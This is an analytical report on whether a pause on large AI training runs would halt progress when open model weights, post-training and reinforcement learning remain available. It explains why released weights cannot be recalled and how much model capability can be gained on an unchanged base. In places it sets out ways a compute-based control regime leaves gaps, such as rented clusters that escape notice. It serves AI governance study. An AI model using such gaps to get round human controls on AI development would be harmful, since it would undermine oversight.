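# How Much a Pause on Large AI Training Runs Would Freeze When Open Model Weights Are Already Released

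## What a training pause stops and what released models leave open

A training pause is a ban or an agreed halt on new AI training runs above some size or capability, for a fixed time or until some condition is met. The idea appeals to people who think AI systems could become dangerous faster than anyone learns to control them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. A government therefore has a fair chance of finding and stopping a very large training run, which makes a pause more practical to enforce.

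Some developers publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model, and anyone can download, run and change them. If every large training run stopped tomorrow, someone with a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest such model in early December 2026, could still train it further on examples or tasks of their own choosing, or on the outputs of a stronger model. They could also connect it to a browser and a code editor, write software that keeps it working on one task for days, or let it reason longer about each question. None of this requires a new large run from scratch, so how much a pause freezes depends on how much such work can improve released models.

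### From pre-training to use

Building a language model starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large body of data. This stage usually takes most of the computation, which is measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a chip). According to Barnett's figures, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do this arithmetic. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language, code and the world, but without further training it mostly continues whatever text it receives.

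Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it on chosen examples, at a small fraction of the cost of pre-training. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries tasks, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make rewarded attempts more likely. Some developers now use a great deal of computation for this stage. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, credits that model's gains to RL across hundreds of subject areas.

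After post-training, the weights stop changing, and running the model on a task is called inference. Users can still get better results at this stage by spending more computation on each task, through longer reasoning or more attempts. They can also build better software around the model, called a scaffold, to give it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Engineers use the term elicitation for the whole effort to get the best out of a given model without new pre-training.

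A pause on large training runs stops new pre-training at the frontier. It covers post-training only if the run is large enough or the rule is worded broadly enough, and proposals differ on both. It does not restrict inference or scaffolds, and some designs exempt them deliberately. For example, the regime Barnett describes prohibits training above a compute threshold but lets people keep running existing AI systems, on the ground that these are not catastrophically dangerous.

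### Why nobody can recall released weights

A closed model runs on its developer's servers, and the developer can withdraw it at any time. In September 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) announced that it would send requests for its older V4-Pro model to the newer V4.1-Flash. Customers of DeepSeek's own service had to accept the switch, but V4-Pro's weights had also been released openly, so anyone who had downloaded them could keep using the model as before.

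Downloaded weights are ordinary files. The weights of Kimi K3, the July 2026 model on which K3.1 Pro builds, take up about 1.56 terabytes in 96 files and fit on one hard drive. They work without any connection to Moonshot. If a government ordered the hosting sites to remove them, new downloads from those sites would stop, but every existing copy would keep working.

Governments could order everyone to delete their copies, but they could not check that everyone had complied. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He argues that verification may be infeasible even for a model that never left its developer, because ordinary training scatters copies across many chips and saves numerous checkpoints. If only a limited group had received the weights, he thinks authorities might still step in to prevent further spread, though they would struggle to show that nobody had made another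 copy. Publicly released weights spread much more widely. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, counted about 410,000 downloads of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 within a month of its release. Automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, so the number of separate holders must be much smaller, but even one per cent of that figure would be thousands of copies.

The holder of a copy doesn't need the developer's permission to improve it, either. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, explains that the permissive MIT and Apache licences let anyone use, modify, sell and redistribute a model so long as they keep the notice. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, while Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss use Apache. Other developers write their own terms, which mostly concern large businesses. Willison (2026) notes that Kimi K3's licence requires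 a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model and take in more than $20 million over twelve months. The terms of Google's older Gemma models go further and reserve a right to restrict use remotely, but Google has no technical means of disabling a copy on someone else's disk. Lambert adds that courts have tested little of this.

People use these freedoms heavily. Developers have built more than 170,000 derivative models on Qwen alone, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). The article is a Chinese news account of a report by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

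Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and code, so nobody outside the company can repeat the pre-training. This hardly matters to someone who wants to improve the model, because the released weights already contain the result of that expensive training.

### The open models of December 2026

The leading open families are mostly Chinese: Kimi from Moonshot AI, GLM from Zhipu, DeepSeek from the company of the same name, and Qwen from Alibaba. OpenAI's gpt-oss dates from August 2025, which is old for this field. Amazon released a large open model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026.

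A model's size determines who can run it. Developers measure size in parameters, which are the numbers that make up a model's weights. The space a model takes up is its number of parameters times the bits used to store each one. At four bits per parameter, a common compressed format, a model needs about half a gigabyte for every billion parameters.

| Model | Weights published | Total parameters | Approximate size at four bits |
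|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion | 280 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | about 120 billion | 60 GB |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 27 billion | 14 GB |

The larger models use only some of their parameters to process each token (a word or piece of a word). Kimi K3, for example, activates 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card. The machine running it must still keep all 2.8 trillion in memory, so the main obstacle is memory rather than arithmetic speed.

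For Kimi K3, that obstacle is real but small compared with what training requires. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a setup guide for a free program that serves models, lists a requirement of about 1,680 gigabytes of GPU memory, which means eight of Nvidia's recent GB300 chips or sixteen of the older H200s. Sixteen chips is roughly a six-hundredth of the lower of Barnett's two figures for training a frontier model. One user reported on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for K3 that the model was working on sixteen H200s about thirteen minutes after the program started. It produced 16.8 tokens a second for a single request and around 147 a second across 54 simultaneous requests, or nearly 13 million tokens a day. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran K3 on 32 H100s, which are older still, at a rental price of $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day. A small company or a well-funded criminal group can pay that,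 and neither would stand out among a cloud provider's ordinary customers.

Smaller models need far less hardware. With its weights stored at four bits each, Qwen3.8-27B fits on one good gaming card. Software can also let a single card run a larger model. Glonce (2026), a news digest, reports that the firm Axel Labs runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, by keeping most of the weights in 468 gibibytes of ordinary system memory. This takes a single expensive workstation that can fit under a desk.

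### How far open models trail the closed frontier

The most recent measurement comes from the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. For each open model, he counts the days between the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat its score and the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

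Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on that index, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed. The model Ergo, which scores 323, was 175 days behind on release. Earlier flagships fell in the same range, from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. Other measures roughly agree. Hugging Face's report gives two to five months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete, measured in human working time.

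So a pause that began on 3 December would have left the public with a model about as good, on this index, as the best closed model of 1 September. That lag is short, but there are several reasons not to rely on it too heavily.

Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the distance to the true frontier is probably longer than the distance to the public one. Another problem is that a single index averages over very uneven abilities. In comparisons that Amazon (2026) published alongside Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by 77.9 to 71.3 on DeepSWE, a public software-engineering test. On Terminal-Bench Science, K3.1 Pro scores 35.7, against 61.2 for Opus 5.5 and 67.9 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On private tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which it had kept out of training, Ergo scored 65.4 and K3.1 Pro 58.6, while GPT-6 Astra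 scored 80.8 and Opus 5.5 scored 85.3. Ergo's lead over Kimi might be discounted because Amazon chose those tasks, but Amazon had no motive to make its own model look fifteen or twenty points worse than its rivals' closed models. The most likely explanation is that open developers do best on the kinds of test they can see.

K3.1 Pro ranked first among open models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, a ranking that draws on real users' sessions with AI agents, according to 问舟 (2026) in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

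During a pause, the difference in score is a better measure than the lag in days. If nobody trained anything, Raschka's running count would still go up by one every day while the difference in ability stayed the same. On 3 December, the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which was 31 points above K3.1 Pro. The index scores each model as its developer released it, so it leaves out any changes that holders of the weights make afterwards, which a pause would not stop.

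### Three things a pause might hold still

People who say a pause would "freeze" AI could mean the best base model, the best system anyone has built on any model, or what the general public can do with AI. A pause on large runs affects each differently.

A pause does the most to freeze the best base model. With no new frontier pre-training, the strongest base model on the first day stays the strongest until a permitted run catches up with it. That could happen, because better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates of this reduction ranging from 3 times to 60 times a year. Under a fixed limit on computation, the largest legal run after two years would match a first-day run 9 times its size at the low estimate and 3,600 times its size at the high one. That range is too wide to plan much around, and Barnett concludes that a pause of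 more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research as well.

Stopping the best system from improving is much harder, as the autumn of 2026 showed. On 20 October the top open model on Artificial Analysis's ranking was MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, explain that it reuses the bases of the previous MiMo version, with far more RL on top. By early December the open leader on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index was K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot describes as a post-trained version of K3. Two developers had taken the open lead within weeks of each other without pre-training a new base model. Both were working on their own models and used a lot of computation, so a pause that counted RL towards its limit might have covered them, but one that counted only pre-training would not have. Closed laboratories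 can do the same with stronger bases that nobody else has, so the best system in the world during a pause would probably be a closed one.

The public starts from a lower level of capability because most of the models people download are tiny. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an account of an earlier Hugging Face report, puts models with under a billion parameters at 83 per cent of all downloads and those above 100 billion at one per cent. But few people need to download a big model to use it. Seven companies were already selling access to Kimi K3 when Willison wrote about it on 27 July. A government can find and regulate those companies, but it cannot do the same with a stranger's private copy.

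The models the public can run could also improve considerably during a pause in which nobody trained anything. Software like Axel Labs' lets large models run on cheaper machines. More importantly, a training pause would not stop laboratories from releasing the weights of stronger models that they had already trained. In early December the Chinese developer MiniMax described M4, a finished model of 2.74 trillion parameters, and promised to release its weights later. A training pause declared that week would not have prevented the release.

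## How much models have improved on an unchanged base

Developers have already improved models without replacing the base, and the size of those gains is one guide to what people could do with released weights during a pause. Raw benchmark scores measure the gains poorly, because ten more points on a maths test and ten more on a coding test may represent very different amounts of progress. Researchers instead either convert each improvement into the extra training compute that would have produced it, or compare finished models whose base models were about equally good.

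### Pricing an improvement in training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed the conversion and called the result the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, a researcher measures the benchmark score of a model trained with compute C, applies a technique such as teaching the model to use a search engine, and measures the score again. The researcher then estimates C', the compute that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score, assuming its developer spent that compute as efficiently as possible. The gain is C'/C.

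Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP answers 40 per cent of the questions on a maths test correctly, and 55 per cent with a calculator. If similar models without calculators need 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training to reach 55 per cent, the gain is 5, because the calculator raises the score on that test as much as a fivefold increase in training compute.

Researchers rarely train the second, larger model just to measure the gain. Davidson and colleagues searched published results, rather than running their own experiments, for cases in which an enhanced model beat a bigger plain one, which gives a lower bound on the gain. One case is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It outscored GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates.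 GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. On question-answering tests, Toolformer beat OPT, which had taken 7 times as much compute as Toolformer, so the gain there was more than 7. Fine-tuning Toolformer used about 0.1 per cent as much compute as pre-training it.

The survey sorts such techniques into five types: giving the model tools, changing the prompt, building scaffolds, choosing among several answers, and producing better data for fine-tuning. The gains and costs vary, as a few of its estimates show.

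| Type | Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Using a web browser to answer questions (WebGPT) | over 13 on a question-answering test | about 0.01% | 1 |
| Prompting | Asking the model to think step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 |
| Scaffolding | An agent that splits up work and learns from mistakes (LATS) | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 |
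| Choosing answers | A second model picks the best of 100 attempts | over 26 on a maths test | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Data | Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | about 2.5% | 1 |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 on science tests, over 67 on maths | about 10% | 1 |

Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. They typically needed one-time compute of less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, so 1 per cent would be $500,000 and 0.01 per cent would be $5,000. Running the model afterwards is often the bigger expense. A company serving millions of customers would struggle to pay 200 times as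 much for every answer, but someone who wants good answers to a few dozen dangerous questions would barely notice the extra expense.

Each of these gains applies to a particular benchmark, whereas extra pre-training tends to improve a model at almost everything. The clearest example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned on human examples and preferences. Its gain at following instructions was equivalent to more than 3,900 times the training compute, but it gained nothing on many other language tests, so it was not equivalent overall to a model trained with that much compute. The figure mostly reflects how poorly suited plain pre-training is to teaching a model to follow instructions.

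The survey also covers only models from 2023 and earlier, and developers now build many of its techniques into their models before releasing them. Kimi K3.1 Pro already follows instructions, uses tools and reasons step by step at release, so a person who downloads it cannot get those gains again. The gain that would matter in a pause is the improvement over a model of that kind, which the survey does not measure.

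It is also unclear how the gains combine. Two techniques may fix the same mistakes, so using both adds little, but they can also reinforce each other. Data cleaning alone had a gain of more than 67 on maths tests, and adding a majority vote over many answers raised it to more than 2,000 on two of those tests. Davidson and colleagues leave open how much combining techniques could gain in total, and say they lack high confidence in any single estimate. They trust the overall pattern more, which seems fair, but researchers tend to publish techniques that worked, on the tests where they worked, and a survey of their papers will share that bias.

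### Pretraining loss as a measure of the base

Comparing finished models avoids the problem of adding up the effects of separate techniques, because a finished model's score reflects everything its developer did to it. The comparison also requires checking whether the two base models were equally good. The usual measure is pretraining loss, also reported as log-perplexity.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how loss is calculated with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.4, the loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.4, about 0.92. The model's loss is the average over every token in text it has not seen, and lower is better. A loss of 0.90 means that the model typically gives the correct next token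 a probability of about 41 per cent, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47 per cent.

Loss measures the raw model before reinforcement learning, so it does not reflect gains from that stage (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Letting a model reason at length before it answers does not improve its loss either, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). So if two models have the same loss and one is much more capable, most of the difference probably comes from what happened after pre-training.

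Laboratories used to keep their models' losses secret. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wanted developers to use loss as a common measure for safety standards. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve and some reasons why loss is not enough by itself, including that models with nearly equal loss can differ a great deal in ability.

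### What the capability scores mean

Kaplan's comparison uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A single benchmark can no longer rank good models once they all score near 100 per cent, which happens quickly, so the index combines many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's overall ability to its expected score. It estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulty together. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an index score.

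The scale's zero point and units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. A 20-point gap therefore equals the difference between those two models, which were released nearly fourteen months apart. The scale is unrelated to Artificial Analysis's Progress Index.

Two other comparisons show how large 20 points is. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. METR tests AI systems, and its time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. By that measure, 20 points is four doublings, which would take a model from tasks of ten minutes to tasks of more than two and a half hours, although the relation may have shifted since. Epoch AI also found that the best score rose by 6 points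 a year among models that do not reason before answering, and by 14 points a year after OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024. Twenty points is more than three years of progress at the first rate and about seventeen months at the second.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's post, lists the losses and the scores on Anthropic's version of the index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the same scores for GPT-4o and o3. Epoch AI's public scores provide a separate check.

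| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's public score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 (December 2024) | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 (April 2025) | about 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | nearly equal to the next two | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (October 2024) | nearly equal | 133 | 134.3 |
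| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | nearly equal | 140 | 141.8 |

Anthropic's version of the index includes many of the company's private tests. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, these scores are not directly comparable with the public ones because few results link the two sets of tests. The agreement in the table is still reassuring, since no model's scores differ by more than two points and the order is the same on both scales. The losses are comparable only within one company, because each company measured them on its own code.

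In the eleven months between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's models gained 22 points on Anthropic's index and about 18 on the public one, with almost no change in loss. The Sonnet models gained 10 to 12 points in eight months. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were reasoning models, trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. They also use far more computation per answer than GPT-4o, so part of the gain comes from longer inference.

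GPT-4.5 shows what OpenAI gained from better pre-training over the same period. It was a larger model with a lower loss, and it did not reason before answering. It beat GPT-4o by about 9 or 10 points, half as much as o3 did. In Davidson and colleagues' terms, o1 is an enhanced model that outscored a larger plain one, so its compute-equivalent gain must exceed the ratio of GPT-4.5's training compute to GPT-4o's. OpenAI has published neither compute figure, so this lower bound can't be calculated.

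The pattern seems to have continued for some time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, though GPT-5.2 scores 27 points higher on the public index. Mowshowitz also puts GPT-4.5 at a similar loss to GPT-5.5, which came out fourteen months later and scores 21 points higher.

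The gains at similar loss did slow down, though. On Epoch AI's public scores, OpenAI's main releases improved by about 23 points a year from GPT-4o to o1, about 13 from o1 to o3, and between 9 and 10 from o3 to GPT-5.2. The scores are uncertain by a few points, which makes the middle figure unreliable, but the drop from first to last is large. One would expect this slowdown if first teaching a model to reason brought a large, one-time gain. The best open models of December 2026 have already been taught to reason, so someone improving them during a pause would start where gains are slower.

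Reinforcement learning could also explain the change of pace at the frontier. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, separates the index scores by company in an analysis added in late 2026. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when its reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's roughly doubled only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both companies got the same one-off speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning, at different times. Others attribute Anthropic's later acceleration to coding agents that help its researchers. The dates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

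### Whether equal loss means the same base

This evidence does not prove that o3 and GPT-4o share a base model. Two bases can predict the same code equally well and still differ in what else they have learned, for example because one was trained on more mathematics or more worked solutions. If OpenAI pre-trained a new base for o3 on data better suited to reasoning, some of the 18 to 22 points came from pre-training, and a pause would have prevented that part of the gain. The identical losses of GPT-4o and o1 fit a shared base. The slightly lower loss of o3 could come from a little further training or from a different base.

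Comparisons over longer periods have another problem, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to cut the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If a model's total loss on a file is 900, its average loss is 0.90 when the file is cut into 1,000 tokens and about 0.95 when it is cut into 950, even though the model predicts the file equally well. Mowshowitz raises the concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for this change. If they don't, GPT-4o's base was better than its loss suggests, and some of the apparent standstill after GPT-4 isn't real. This weakens the 27-point comparison with GPT-5.2 but doesn't affect the one between GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which use the same tokenizer.

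There is less of this doubt about open models, because their developers usually state which base they used. DeepSeek built R1, its first widely used reasoning model, on the base of its V3 model. V3 scores 133.1 on the public index, and R1, released 25 days later, scores 139.7. Moonshot AI made a reasoning model, K2 Thinking, from K2 four months after K2 came out. K2 scores 140.6 and K2 Thinking scores 146.1. These gains of 6.6 and 5.5 points are much smaller than o3's, but each equals about a year of progress at the pace before reasoning models.

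Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, published at the end of November 2026, is the broadest test on open models. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and measured each base model's loss in a way that does not depend on the tokenizer. He then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's index score from its base's loss and its release date, and which accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in scores. For models whose bases had the same loss, the estimated improvement is 6.9 points a year (95 per cent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year over roughly the same period, so about 52 per cent of their gain (interval 35 to 75 per cent) did not depend on better loss.

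This is the most useful single figure for judging what a pause leaves open, because it concerns models that people can download. But Ivanov compared different models released at different times, rather than following one base as its owners kept improving it. The release date in his formula stands in for everything except loss that improved over those eighteen months, including training data that suits later reinforcement learning. The developers of these models also had computing clusters and large research staffs, which most holders of a downloaded copy lack. Epoch AI adds that some evidence suggests open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively than others do, so part of the 6.9 points may come from that tuning.

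Some of the error could be in the opposite direction. During the period Ivanov studied, developers could improve both the base model and the stages that came after it. In a pause, they might put all their effort into those later stages, and he is unsure whether his result would still hold.

### Pre-training speeds up again

The 2026 loss figures weaken the case, plausible at the end of 2025, that a ban on new pre-training would hold back very little. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to the releases in Pachocki's data on 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest internal model.

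GPT-4.5's advantage over GPT-4o was 0.028. A one-year freeze would have set OpenAI back by slightly less than that at the old rate of improvement, and would set it back by more than five times as much at the new rate. Converting these figures into points on the index would be rash, because the only guide is a single pair of models that also differed in other ways. But lower loss has clearly brought important gains. According to overfeed.news's summary of Pachocki's post, OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results in mathematics from a model with a loss of about 0.76.

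Anthropic's unreleased models seem to follow the same course. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the company's internal model from November has a much lower loss than its predecessors and is markedly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2. These gains may not have required enormous runs. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, many of them far less. If much of the fall in loss comes from better methods rather than bigger runs, a pause that limits only the size of runs would hold back less of it.

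The bend in OpenAI's curve may have a less dramatic explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years and then fixed the problem. Around March 2026 it finished a model, code-named Spud, that used two years of accumulated research at once. It then had enough spare computing power to run several larger versions in quick succession. On this account, the curve is steep because OpenAI is catching up on delayed progress, and it should flatten once the backlog is gone.

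The published figures allow a rough check on how much this would matter. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 in March 2023, and OpenAI had reached about 0.76 by November 2026. That is an average fall of about 0.04 a year, roughly twice the rate Cotra and colleagues found before the bend and about a quarter of the rate after it. So even if gw is right, the standstill of 2023 to 2025 was misleading, and a pause on pre-training would hold back more than one would expect from those years.

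The bend might also come partly from how OpenAI measured it. The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company acknowledges is small. Developers have emphasized code more in recent training, so newer models might improve faster on this sample than on ordinary writing. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised that objection, and he also worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is but does not rule it out.

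Ivanov measured open models on code, web pages and a mixture of other text, all written after the models' training data ended. The results on the three sets rose and fell together, and his estimate hardly changed with the choice of text. This makes it a little less likely that using code created the bend in OpenAI's curve, although he tested other companies' models on other text. A small sample matters more for tiny differences, such as the 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3, than for a fall from about 0.90 to 0.76.

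If the acceleration is real, the balance in Ivanov's estimate may already have shifted towards pre-training. His sample ends in July 2026, only five months after the bend, and contains no OpenAI or Anthropic flagships. Nobody has measured how far the two kinds of progress depend on each other. A better base may let reinforcement learning go further, in which case the gains from later training on a frozen base would run out sooner than past rates suggest. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, say it is unclear how much future post-training progress depends on better base models, and think it plausible that the existing ones are already good enough for very large gains.

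## Reinforcement learning on an existing base model

Much of the improvement at equal pretraining loss came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. It needs only a base model, suitable tasks and a lot of chips, without human-written solutions or a stronger model to copy. Someone with released weights could therefore, in principle, continue it throughout a pause.

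### How the training works

The developer first collects tasks whose answers a program can check. Maths problems with numerical answers work well because the program only has to compare two numbers, and so do programming exercises that come with tests. The model then attempts each task several times. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ, and some may be right and others wrong. The program gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

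The next step compares each attempt with the rest of its group. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used for its first reasoning models, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

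The algorithm then adjusts the weights so that tokens in correct attempts become a little more likely and tokens in wrong attempts a little less likely, in proportion to the advantages. Large jumps make training unstable, so the algorithm limits how much any single update can gain by changing a token's probability and penalises drifting too far from an earlier copy of the model. The model attempts the next batch of tasks with the new weights, and the cycle repeats hundreds or thousands of times.

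How much the model learns from a task depends on how often it succeeds:

| Correct attempts out of eight | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success, but a group of attempts that all fail has no effect on the model. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the problems a model most needs to learn from, those just beyond its current ability, are the most likely to produce such groups. Developers therefore look for tasks that the model gets right some of the time.

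### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is the clearest public case of reinforcement learning transforming an existing base model. DeepSeek applied GRPO to the base version of its V3 model, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them per token, without fine-tuning it first. The rewards covered only whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning and answer followed the required format. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each.

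After 10,400 steps, the model's average score on AIME 2024, an American secondary-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of many answers to each question raised it to 86.7 per cent. DeepSeek had not shown the model any examples of careful reasoning, yet words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent in its answers. The answers also grew much longer, so part of the gain came from using more computation on each question.

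The run used 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, it cost $202,000. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the run's compute at 3.75 per cent of that used to pre-train the same base model. The $202,000 excludes salaries, earlier experiments on a smaller model and the work of assembling the questions, so a newcomer would have to spend more.

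The starting score of 15.6 per cent is the raw base model's, which makes the improvement look larger than it would to most people who download a model. The ordinary V3 chat model already scored 39.2 per cent. R1, the more polished reasoning model that DeepSeek released alongside R1-Zero, scored 79.8 per cent, about twice the chat model's score and five times the base model's.

The base model might also have seen some of the test questions during pre-training. DeepSeek removed training texts that closely matched test questions, but admits that paraphrased versions could have remained. Memorised answers probably explain little of the improvement, though, because R1 scored 78.8 per cent on a Chinese mathematics olympiad held after V3's training data ended, while the V3 chat model scored 43.2 per cent.

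R1-Zero was unpleasant to use because it mixed English and Chinese within one answer, and its training had done little to improve its writing or its answers to general questions. DeepSeek fixed these problems in R1 with further rounds of fine-tuning and RL, which brought the total for both models to 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000. Someone who wanted a model for a single technical task could have skipped those rounds.

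### A coding company and a released Chinese model

DeepSeek was working on its own base model, but Cursor, an American company that makes an AI coding tool, has shown what an outside company can do with someone else's. In March 2026 it introduced Composer 2, a coding model built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, an open model with just over a trillion parameters. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first continued the pre-training on a large body of code and then ran RL on realistic programming tasks, with the same tools the model would use in the finished product. Cursor uses a variant of the algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because that division magnifies trivial differences between attempts when every attempt in a group is equally correct.

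The table gives Cursor's measurements, with the developers' own figures in brackets where they exist.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

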